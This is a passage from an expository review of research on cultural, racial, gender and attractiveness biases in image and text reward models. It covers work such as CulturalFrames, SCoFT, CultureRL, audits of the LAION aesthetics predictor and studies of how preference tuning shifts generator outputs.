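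Three raters from the relevant country judged whether each picture matched its prompt fully, partly or not at all. If it didn't fully match, they said whether the picture missed something the prompt stated, something unstated that people from that culture would expect, or both.

Raters gave less than full marks 44 percent of the time. In those ratings, pictures missed a stated expectation 68 percent of the time and an unstated one 49 percent of the time, or about 30 percent and 22 percent of all ratings. These figures overlap because some pictures missed both.

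The kind of mistake varied by country. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the comments were about things the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, most were about things it had not stated, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes. A developer who checked pictures only against the prompt would therefore find most of the problems Germans noticed but miss most of those Japanese people noticed.

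Better generators made fewer mistakes. GPT-Image had an average match of 0.85 out of 1, while the open model Flux had 0.63. But for six of the ten countries, raters found the commercial models' pictures more stereotypical than the open models'. Google's Imagen 3 also refused 290 of the prompts, mainly because of its rules against depicting children, which protect children but can also exclude ordinary family scenes.

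Nayak and colleagues tried adding detail to prompts instead of tuning the model. They took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had an AI model add details about objects, family roles, setting and mood. Flux's average score for matching the prompt rose from 7.3 to 8.4. Both averages came from an automatic scorer, so local raters still need to confirm the gain. Some of the gain may also be chance, because prompts selected for their low scores often score higher on a second attempt.

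### How well automatic scorers track local raters

Developers can't ask people in ten countries about every picture, so they rely on automatic scorers. Nayak and colleagues compared several scorers with the local raters. UnifiedReward was the best at judging how well pictures matched their prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.31 with the raters. The raters' correlation with one another was only 0.38, so part of the scorer's apparent weakness comes from disagreement among the raters.

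The gap was wider for the overall score, where the best scorer reached 0.31 and people reached 0.42. All the scorers did poorly on image quality, and one built to judge quality had a correlation of about zero. HPSv2, an earlier version of the reward model HPSv3, also did relatively poorly on the overall score, despite its training on human preferences. Nayak and colleagues think the likely cause is a narrow range of annotators and prompts.

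A scorer can also reach a reasonable score for the wrong reasons. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o, gives a written explanation for each score. Four language models compared these explanations with the human raters' complaints and rated their agreement at an average of 2.19 out of 5. When the researchers gave VIEScore guidelines based on those for human raters, the average rose only to 2.37, and the correlation between its scores and the raters' scores for matching the prompt rose from 0.30 to 0.32.

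Training on human judgments seems to help more than improving the instructions. UnifiedReward was trained on a broad mix of human ratings that did not focus on culture. Its correlation for matching the prompt was 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built on.

### A reward model trained on local judgments

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a scorer on the local raters' judgments in the *CulturalFrames* data. They paired pictures for the same prompt and treated the one that local raters had scored higher as the winner. They then used these pairs to adapt a fairly small vision-language model, with about 4 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

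The scoring model differs from the usual design in two ways. Every prompt includes the same instruction to look for suitable details in family life, greetings, dining, religion and festivals, and to penalize generic stereotypes. The part that produces the score also has access to an early representation of the picture, in which small objects such as utensils are still distinct. The model takes 0.21 seconds per picture, compared with 2.82 seconds for the rival scorer VQAScore, which would help in reinforcement learning.

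| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Pearson correlation with raters | Kendall correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| PickScore | 68.0% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| VQAScore | 76.8% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores rise and fall with the raters' scores, while the Kendall correlation measures only how well they match the raters' ordering of the pictures. The new model is barely better than VQAScore at matching that order.

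The model's 83.5 percent accuracy applies to relatively clear cases, because Chang and Chen removed the roughly 9 percent of pairs whose scores from raters were too close. That left 3,323 pairs, of which they kept about 15 percent, or roughly 500, for the final test. Chang and Chen also acknowledge that the scorers it outperformed had not trained on this kind of data. The fixed instruction seems to matter a great deal, because accuracy fell to 74.7 percent without it. But the researchers removed it only for testing, so the model may have done worse partly because the input was unfamiliar.

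Chang and Chen propose their model as a reward for reinforcement learning or DPO, but they have not tuned a generator with it, and no one else appears to have done so. A scorer that ranks one clear pair in six wrongly could still be useful, but tuning might push a generator toward images that the scorer wrongly rates highly. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tested reward models for language on ten cultures and found that their scores depended mostly on surface features. An image generator tuned on such a score might add flags, costumes and ritual objects whether or not they belong in the scene.

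The examples that Chang and Chen give are mostly factual mistakes. In one picture, a German church does not look like a church. In another, the sticks of Japanese taiko drummers miss the drums, and in a third, a Brazilian feijoada has something like green peas instead of black beans. People who know these subjects would largely agree that the pictures are wrong. It is less clear what the score would mean if people from the same country disagreed about what a picture should show.

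### Learning from photographs that people chose

Developers can also ask people for good examples instead of votes. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues did this in *SCoFT* (2024) for China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria. For each country, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for five years or more. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures from web searches or their own photographs, so each country had only 150 to 200 pictures.

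Training on so few pictures can make a generator copy them. SCoFT therefore includes a penalty for memorizing, and it uses the generator's own mistakes as further training material:

1. The program takes a picture that a contributor chose, such as a Korean couple in traditional dress, and estimates how far each part of the scene is from the camera.
2. The original generator draws new pictures with the same layout and a plainer caption ending in "in Korea". These show how the generator imagines Korea.
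3. Training moves the generator's output closer to the contributor's picture and further from the original generator's versions.

The layouts match, so most of the remaining differences should be in cultural details such as clothes. The program compares the pictures by their general content rather than pixel by pixel.

Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the generator, where 1 was best and 4 was worst. The original Stable Diffusion had an average rank of 3.07 for both cultural representation and offensiveness, while the full method averaged 1.84 and 1.78. A simpler version, with the memorization penalty but without the comparison against the generator's own pictures, averaged 2.56 for cultural representation, so about two fifths of the gain came from that simpler training on the contributors' pictures. Indian participants slightly preferred a version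 without the comparison step to the full method.

The ranks were almost identical on all four questions, which also covered stereotypes and how well the picture matched its description. Participants may simply have put their favorite pictures first each time. Ranks are also relative, so the results do not show how offensive any of the pictures were.

Liu and colleagues noticed that tuning tended to make the pictures look more modern, which they consider a reduction in stereotypes. They have a point, because Stable Diffusion had often drawn shabby buildings when asked for traditional ones. But how modern a country should look is also a question of values, and a handful of contributors per country effectively decided it. People who are proud of old village houses might have chosen other pictures.

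### National projects in Russia and Qatar

Two later projects used many more pictures and gave the developer more control over what counted as the culture. In *CRAFT*, Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues (2025) worked on Kandinsky 3.1, an image generator from the Russian company Sber. They drew up 17 categories of a "Russian cultural code", including literature, holidays, food and famous people, and used their own cultural analysis to select about 8,000 items. They then searched the web for pictures of each item.

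Training on the raw search results worked badly, so people filtered the pictures. They also wrote more accurate captions than an automatic program could. For example, the program described Yuri Pimenov's painting *New Moscow* at length without recognising it. Human evaluators found that the tuned model represented Russian culture better.

The filtering rules let reviewers accept pictures that included elements of other post-Soviet nations' cultures. This may be reasonable for depicting a shared Soviet past, but people in Kazakhstan or Georgia might object to their traditions appearing under a Russian label. Vasilev and colleagues defend cultural adaptation as a way to reduce the excessive influence of globalization and Western culture. Adaptation can do that and still give one nation too much influence over how its neighbours are portrayed.

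Qatar's project is more recent and deals more with norms. According to *Fanar* (2025), the country's communications ministry sponsored the first version of Fanar, an Arabic-centred AI platform, to develop "sovereign AI". *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes a new image generator for use in Qatari, Arabic and Islamic settings. Its developers distinguish between knowledge, such as what Doha's Museum of Islamic Art looks like, and preference, such as how people should dress when the prompt does not specify it.

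Fanar's developers used more than 23,000 search terms to collect over two million pictures, filtered out nudity, violence and poor-quality images, and tuned the generator FLUX.1-schnell on about 480,000 pictures. The chapter's summary mentions DPO, but the detailed account describes only training on captioned pictures, so Fanar is better evidence about selecting examples than about human feedback. The deployed system also rewrites each user's prompt to "enforce" cultural constraints, so its pictures reflect both the tuning and the rewritten prompts.

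Human annotators reviewed 1,000 evaluation prompts, and Google's Gemini scored the pictures on 12 criteria, including correct clothing and modesty. Tuning raised the generator's cultural compliance score from 78.9 to 85.5 out of 100. OpenAI's ChatGPT scored 85.2 without tuning for this purpose, and it did much better on following instructions, with 96.9 compared with 78.4.

Gemini may be able to recognize a thobe, the long robe that many Gulf men wear, but its ratings of modest dress are weak evidence of what people in Qatar think. The examples in *Fanar 2.0* range from Qatari men playing backgammon to a stylish woman at a rooftop cafe in Beirut. People in Doha and Beirut may have different ideas of suitable clothing, as may neighbours in either city. An average score for "Arabic" culture cannot show whether the generator's output reflects those differences.

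### Turning survey answers into rewards

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the World Values Survey to tune a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for nine countries. The method produces text rather than images, but it deals with contested norms much more directly than teaching a model through pictures does.

The researchers looked for survey questions on which the most common answer differed between countries, and had GPT-4o select those related to central cultural themes. This left 62 questions, which they sorted into eight groups. For each country and question, they turned the most common answer into a statement. For example, one statement for Turkey is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.

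During training, the model answers a question and the program finds the closest group of statements for the chosen country. GPT-4o-mini then assigns a reward, which is +1 if the answer supports at least one statement and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive.

This treats the most common view as the norm for the whole country. Suppose 55 percent of people agree that work should come first and 45 percent disagree. An answer that expresses the minority's view earns −1, the same as if only 5 percent held it. In ordinary preference tuning, some raters can at least vote for a minority view, but here the disagreement is lost before training begins.

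The table compares the original model with two versions that were each tuned for a single country, one trained on sample answers and the other with CultureRL. The first three rows show how closely the model's answers match the World Values Survey (higher is better). The last three show its distance from Geert Hofstede's published scores for the country (lower is better).

| Measure and model | Iraq | Turkey | United States |
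|---|---|---|---|
| Survey match, original | 70.8 | 71.5 | 74.4 |
| Survey match, sample answers | 75.0 | 75.9 | 76.6 |
| Survey match, CultureRL | 86.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Hofstede distance, original | 81.9 | 252.4 | 251.6 |
| Hofstede distance, sample answers | 123.6 | 157.8 | 154.2 |
| Hofstede distance, CultureRL | 62.2 | 111.3 | 131.4 |

The survey match is partly circular because the rewards came from the same survey. The Hofstede result, which also improved in all three countries, is better evidence because it uses a different questionnaire. But both tests compare the model with a country as a whole, so neither shows whether the model treats people with minority views fairly.

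Zhao and colleagues also compared longer answers to open questions. GPT-4o chose the better answer and was given the country's list of majority statements to do so, so it was likely to favour answers that agreed with the majority. They checked the reward against human labels on only 101 answers, all for China, and it matched them 81 percent of the time.

One open-ended question was whether someone who has completely cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model tuned for Iraq with CultureRL answered yes, citing the importance of family in Iraqi culture. The model trained on sample answers responded that the matter was complex and listed things to consider. Zhao and colleagues regard the first answer as better aligned with Iraqi culture. But an Iraqi who left an abusive family might find the second more helpful, and no Iraqi is obliged to agree with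 the most common survey answer.

### Visible features and contested norms

CultureRL shows that developers can push a model to take a position on a disputed question, but it doesn't show that the people who live with the dispute would accept the result. The best evidence of acceptance comes from Montreal and SCoFT, where people from the communities compared the pictures. Their judgments are evidence of improvement in visible things, such as clearer walkways or more recognizable clothes and buildings, but much weaker evidence about what a community considers proper.

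Accuracy is probably easier to steer, both because it is easier to check and because it leaves less room for disagreement. A photograph can show a generator what a samovar, a sacred fire or a headscarf looks like. But it can't settle how often women should wear headscarves when the prompt doesn't say, and people who know the culture equally well can disagree about that.

None of these projects tuned a generator toward a norm known to divide a community and then asked people on each side about the results. For clothing in Qatar, such a test would need women who want modest dress by default and women who do not. Both groups would judge the outputs for the same ordinary prompts before and after tuning, and the researchers would report each group's answers separately. They would also need to check whether the tuned generator still produces different clothes when a woman asks for them.

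## Checking whose taste image reward models hold

Few developers could run such a test for every community their generator serves, and many tune on a reward model that someone else trained. They may know how many votes went into it and still not know what it scores highly. Researchers have begun to audit these models from outside, using three main methods:

- They score a large existing collection, such as a museum's, and see which pictures come out on top.
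- They score pictures that match except for one feature, such as the gender of the person shown.
- They optimize a picture toward a higher score and record what changes.

The pictures in a collection are real, but they differ in many ways at once. Matched pictures isolate one feature, but a computer usually has to make them. Optimization is closest to what happens in tuning, but the outcome also depends on the generator. Nayak and colleagues measured agreement with local raters for several scorers, and Chang and Chen measured it for their own. Such agreement shows how often a score is wrong, but not whom it favours.

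### Scoring a museum

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores how good a picture looks, roughly from 1 to 10, without using the prompt. The nonprofit LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion pictures from a collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection.

For *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 images, or about 7 in 10,000, scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality in research on image generators. The table shows results for some of the museum's departments.

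| Department | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
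| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that medium may explain part of the gap in scores, so the zeros for African, Oceanian, Egyptian and Islamic art are not necessarily a judgment on those cultures. Greek and Roman art also has a zero, and the lowest median of all, although Westerners have prized it for centuries. European sculpture and decorative art had almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. These departments hold many three-dimensional objects, while nearly all the top-scoring works are flat. The top-scoring works are 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works. To separate medium from culture, someone would have to compare paintings with paintings and pots with pots.

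Medium probably doesn't fully explain this result. The Asian department also covers Chinese and Indian painting, yet all 60 of its top images seem to be Japanese prints. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two nineteenth-century artists known for landscapes, made 55 of them. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the predictor scores Japanese art in general.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Most are by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, so culture varies much less. About 12 percent of the cityscapes scored at least 6.5, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, and to one of 762 by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is better described as "a measure of photorealism". That explains the low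 scores for abstract art, but a third of the Met's top images are woodblock prints, which are not photorealistic. A tendency to score recognisable scenes and people highly fits both results better.

Such a filter can still affect cultures unequally. It would remove a larger share of the images from a tradition that is mainly carving, weaving or abstract pattern than from one that is mainly landscape painting, even if the predictor never responded to culture itself.

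The audit of LAION's own selection relied on captions. Pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than average to score 6.5 or more, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Pictures whose captions mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians also did better than those whose captions mention Jews or Muslims. These are rough signals, because captions often leave out who is in a picture, and the search for "white" would also have counted captions that use the word for the colour.

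### How the predictor was made

Schuhmann trained the predictor on ratings of 428,632 images from three sources:

- 255,530 photographs from an English-language contest website, which its members had posted and voted on between 2002 and 2012, with an average of 210 votes each
- 146,372 AI-generated pictures that 294 AI enthusiasts had rated, usually with one rating per picture
- 26,730 web images that 18 AI enthusiasts had rated, to help the predictor judge pictures containing text

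In the second source, the 50 most active of the 294 raters supplied 87 percent of the ratings, so the range of taste is narrower than the headcount implies. According to the source's documentation, the raters were largely Western and educated, and their taste would lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

Taylor and colleagues pieced this history together from public documents and an unlisted video in which Schuhmann explains the work. He chose the predictor's design by looking at its results, and he included each dataset once because that best suited his "subjective taste". He also invited others to improve on the predictor. Contest voters had rated most of the images, so Taylor and colleagues somewhat overstate his role when they say that he designed the predictor to his own taste, though he did choose by eye the version that others would use.

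The three sets of ratings also measured different things. The enthusiasts rated each picture on its own, while contest voters compared photographs on a set theme. Photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The contest data included how much voters disagreed, and the most divisive photographs were often unconventional. Schuhmann trained on the average score, so a photograph that half the voters loved and half disliked counted the same as one that everybody found mediocre.

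This history makes the predictor's scores easier to understand, but it doesn't prove where they came from. The predictor is a small network on top of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the web with their captions, so some of the pattern may come from CLIP. Retraining the predictor on other people's ratings of the same pictures would show how much the raters mattered.

### Optimizing toward the score

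Abdel Magid and colleagues applied noise optimization to three one-step generators, adjusting the noise 100 times for each picture.

One set of prompts described full-body photos of people in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating pizza, and gave the person's gender and sometimes their race. A classifier checked the pictures for sexualized content before and after optimization. With PickScore as the reward, the share it flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The researchers counted anything rated above "neutral", so the increase includes mildly revealing pictures as well as explicit ones. The amount of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

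The test for race used prompts that named only an occupation and a setting, such as a doctor working in a hospital. Generators seldom draw a varied mix of people for such prompts, so the researchers had to create varied starting points:

1. Another generator, FLUX, drew three reference pictures for each combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations.
2. A program searched for starting noise that would produce, for example, a Black woman when the prompt said only "doctor".
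3. The researchers optimized that noise for a higher reward and compared the person's apparent race and gender before and after.

Among people in the images who did not look White at the start, 76 percent did after optimization with ImageReward and 89 percent did with HPS, compared with 36 percent with CLIP's score of how well a picture matches its prompt. People who looked White at the start nearly always stayed that way. Optimization with ImageReward also turned 39 percent of women into men.

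Some of this shift may come from the generators. The search had deliberately found unusual noise, so almost any further change might bring back the generator's usual doctor, who may well be White. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues optimized for a lower score, most of the people pictured who had not looked White still did not, which suggests the scores matter. The percentages are less reliable for judging which scorer is worst, because the researchers used a different optimization strength for each.

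The race labels are a weaker part of the study. The researchers took portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race, and averaged CLIP's representations of each group. They then gave each generated person the label of the closest average. But CLIP was also one of the audited scorers, HPS was built from CLIP, and another version of CLIP had guided the search for starting noise. If optimization changed a picture's lighting or polish, CLIP might place it closer to the White portraits even if a person saw no change in race. The published examples suggest that many changes are real, but people would need to label a sample to show how many.

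The one-step generators also limit the results, because they are trained to imitate slower models and may have added biases of their own. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge this and leave tuning to other work, so the 89 percent figure does not predict what would happen if a developer tuned a current generator on HPS.

### Comparing matched pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest. The order was the same when the prompt described a "dishonest" person, so the models were not simply matching White people to flattering descriptions. When prompts named occupations, the scores tended to favour whichever gender holds most of those jobs in the United States. This pattern may reflect which pictures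 are common on the web more than anyone's taste.

Other pictures can give a different ranking. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used FLUX to make pictures of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 everyday things, such as baking or fishing. They scored the pictures against prompts that described the subject only as a "person". White people had the lowest average score from one version of HPS and the second lowest from a later version, though the differences were small. Both studies tested HPS, so any claim that it favours White people should specify the pictures and prompts used.

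*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows that generated pictures can be misleading. Xu tested four scorers on 210 photographs of real faces and 54 generated pictures of people, making the skin in each picture lighter or darker in small steps and leaving everything else unchanged.

On the generated faces, the LAION predictor's score rose as the skin got darker. Choosing the highest-scoring of four versions darkened the skin by about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to classify skin. This shift did not appear on the real photographs, where the unedited version usually scored higher than both the lighter and darker ones. Lightening or darkening only the background lowered the score by about as much, so the score seems to drop because the photograph was altered, not because of the skin tone. With HPSv2, choosing the highest-scoring version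 favoured darker skin on generated faces and slightly lighter skin on real ones.

An audit that used only generated faces would therefore have reported a strong bias that real photographs do not show. But Xu's test is also narrow, because race involves much more than skin lightness. Xu says the results neither confirm nor refute the findings of Abdel Magid and colleagues. Even a scorer that penalizes every edit to a person's photograph could consistently score one group of people above another.

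### Attractive faces

Most of these audits examine the scorers and leave open whether the raters behind them had the same tastes. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested people directly, analysing answers from 47 participants who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some ranked them by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. All participants were told that the faces were AI-generated, but half the faces were real photographs of celebrities. Afterwards, participants rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face was.

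The analysis compared the two real photographs in each set, which should be of similar technical quality. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only quality. The tendency was stronger among those asked about aesthetic preference (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 percent of the time), which is suggestive for a group of 47. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their ranking may have influenced the rating.

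Public leaderboards use votes of this kind to rank image generators, often with Elo ratings, a chess system in which players gain points by winning and gain more for beating strong opponents. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a contest between less attractive real faces and more attractive generated ones. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about two thirds of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points.

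The average gap in attractiveness was 34 points out of 100 in the first contest and 10 in the second, so the results do not show that people prefer generated faces as such. Mannering and colleagues also chose the pairings to bring out the effect. On a real leaderboard, where many prompts have nothing to do with faces, a generator would gain less from drawing attractive people.

Mannering and colleagues then tested seven scorers on 16,000 edited versions of 100 celebrity portraits. Each edit was meant to change one of 40 features, such as age, hair colour or attractiveness. For four of the five models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation with attractiveness was 0.30. Because an edit can change other things too, they also tested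 HPSv3 on two sets of real photographs, and the correlation was 0.35 in both.

ImageReward's lower figure might come from its instructions to raters, which emphasized personal taste less than those for the other models. That would fit with the participants showing less of this bias when asked about quality. But ImageReward is also designed differently from the other four models, so the instructions may not be the reason.

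Generators tuned on the reward models picked up their bias. When Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1, its faces became more attractive on average, according to a program they had trained to predict attractiveness. After they tuned a small face generator on PickScore, its faces looked younger and were more often female, and many that had not looked White now did. Noise optimization with HPSv2.1 raised attractiveness even when the prompt asked for an unattractive face.

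### From votes to videos

Developers made PickScore and HPSv2 by training CLIP further on human votes, so comparing them with CLIP gives a rough idea of what that training added. Attractiveness was not among the five features most strongly linked to CLIP's score, so the attractiveness bias probably came from preference training. The participants' rankings make the raters a likely source. The shift toward White people is harder to attribute to the raters, because optimizing with CLIP already caused some of it.

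Cai and colleagues tracked gender preferences from votes to reward models to a tuned video generator. They analysed votes in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. In the dataset behind HPSv2.0, voters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, they favoured women for 11 of 18. Gender may not have been the reason, since the two pictures also differed in other ways.

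The reward models leaned in the same directions as the votes. Cai and colleagues standardized the scores and subtracted the average for women from the average for men. The difference was −0.07 for CLIP, +0.60 for HPSv2.0, −0.10 for HPSv2.1 and −0.12 for PickScore. They then tuned a video generator on each preference model.

| Reward model used for tuning | Score gap, men minus women | Videos that showed men | Videos that showed White people |
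|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |

The last two columns convert the published scores into percentages. The prompts for measuring gender named an ethnic group but no gender, while those for measuring ethnicity used only the word "person". Three vision-language models labelled the people in the videos, and their labels matched human judgments well for gender and somewhat less well for ethnicity.

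Preference tuning therefore does not always make a gender bias worse. HPSv2.0 strengthened the generator's bias toward men, while the other two reduced it. For ethnicity, the share of White people rose from 89% to 93% after tuning with HPSv2.1, although Cai and colleagues report that it reduced their overrepresentation. The results differ because Cai and colleagues measured each group against an equal share and seem to have counted only the groups that appeared, so the baseline changed from model to model. No Black or East Asian people appeared after tuning with either version of HPS, but they had appeared in only about 12 of 420 videos before.

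Cai and colleagues also report that 43 percent of preferred pictures in the HPSv2.0 dataset showed White people, which they interpret as a preference among voters. But many of the pictures voters chose from may have shown White people, and HPSv2.0's low scores for that group fit this explanation better.

The strongest evidence that training labels can cause a bias comes from two reward models that Cai and colleagues skewed on purpose. They used 2.94 million pairs of pictures that showed the same activity and ethnic group but people of different genders. For one reward model they always labeled the man as the better choice, and for the other, the woman. The share of men in the generated videos was 90 percent before tuning, 98 percent after tuning with the first reward model, and 65 percent after tuning with the second. Because the researchers chose the labels, the experiment shows the effect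 of one-sided labels but not how one-sided real raters are.

A reward model's lean also predicts the direction of the change in the videos better than the size of that change. The reward model trained always to choose women had a score gap of −0.74, but tuning on HPSv2.1, which had a gap of only −0.10, shifted the videos slightly further toward women. A developer who finds a small lean in a reward model can't assume that tuning on it will have a small effect.

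### Removing a bias from the score

Cai and colleagues suggest countering a biased generator with a reward model that leans the other way. Mannering and colleagues correct the score instead. They want attractiveness to affect it only when the prompt asks for it, so for other prompts they use:

corrected score = original score + b × predicted attractiveness + c

A program chooses b and c so that the corrected score carries as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original score. The correction was fitted on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested on another 9,000 from each. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the correlation between HPSv3's score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09.

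The developer can make this correction without retraining the reward model. But the predictions of attractiveness come from a program trained on other people's ratings of real faces, and it reproduced those ratings only 81 percent of the time on one of its two datasets. The correction therefore removes the beauty standard of the people who rated those photographs. If HPSv3's raters found other faces beautiful, the score still reflects that part of their taste.

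## Checking whose values language models learn from feedback

PickScore and HPSv2 were fine-tuned from CLIP, and some of the bias in their scores predates the human votes used to train them. Similarly, a chatbot's answer about immigration or family duty may reflect both the raters who compared its outputs and the web pages it learned from. A third source is supervised fine-tuning, usually done between pretraining and preference tuning, in which developers train the model on example answers to teach it to follow requests. A developer who wants to change a model's values needs to know which step produced them.

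### Reward models that start out different

A reward model for text is usually a language model that a developer has retrained to produce a score. Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models keep the leanings of the language models they started from. They took ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. They asked each one questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it scored different words as answers. The question had 54 versions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

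The researchers then compared two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just scoring some words highly regardless of the question. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

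However, both families scored communion words highly. On average, the top ten words for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 and 2.3 respectively. Christian and colleagues also report that Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. These moral differences are less convincing because only the one for care reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The others may have more to do with particular words than with values.

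To find the source, the researchers looked at how likely the underlying language models were to give each word as an answer. A small Llama and a small Gemma differed in the same way, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions. For a wider comparison of instruction-tuned models, they gave each word this score:

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A positive score means the word is more probable under Llama. The first factor keeps words that both models are very unlikely to produce from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

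### How much preference data it takes

The ten reward models came from several developers who used different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma and used the same preference pairs and training settings for both. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma-based model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

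They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and the gap closed only at about 100,000. When they started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 instead, the reward model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the Llama-based one at 106,000 pairs. They report the same for Gemma in the main text, but mention only Llama in the appendix. Another team's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models still differed after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserves some of the starting model's language ability, which may also have preserved its leanings.

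The paper's title, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, slightly overstates what these runs show. Meta, Google and Alibaba had already tuned the starting models, so the runs show that a reward model inherits something from its starting model, but not that all of it came from pretraining. The evidence for pretraining comes from comparing the pretrained versions of just two models, one small Llama and one small Gemma. The researchers also judged the runs by a single question. And when two reward models converge, they may still differ from the raters, who were never asked to choose between love and freedom.

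Still, 100,000 pairs is a lot for a community project; the Montreal team had about a third as many. A text project the size of Montreal's might end up with a reward model that reflects the choice of Llama or Gemma as much as the residents' votes. If the generator and the reward model start from the same model, that model influences the result through both, and weakening the KL penalty reduces only its influence through the generator.

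### GPT-3 before tuning

In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2021, before the company tuned its models extensively. More than 93 percent of GPT-3's training data was in English. The researchers gave it laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures, asked for summaries, and compared the values in the summaries with those in the originals.

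Several summaries changed the message of the original text. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a case for controlling immigration, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism as dating advice. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, possibly because the documents' writers had already looked for wording that many countries could accept.

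These examples suggest that a model can acquire an American outlook without any raters. But an untuned model is trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, so a strange summary may just be a failure to summarise, as the dating advice appears to be. The researchers were also particularly interested in texts that differ from majority American views, which made drift toward those views easier to find than drift away from them. Even this GPT-3 was not entirely unmodified, since OpenAI kept adding content filters and the answers improved noticeably between two rounds of tests. That version no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

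### What later training changes

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through the training steps after pretraining. They asked saved versions of each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92 percent of them.

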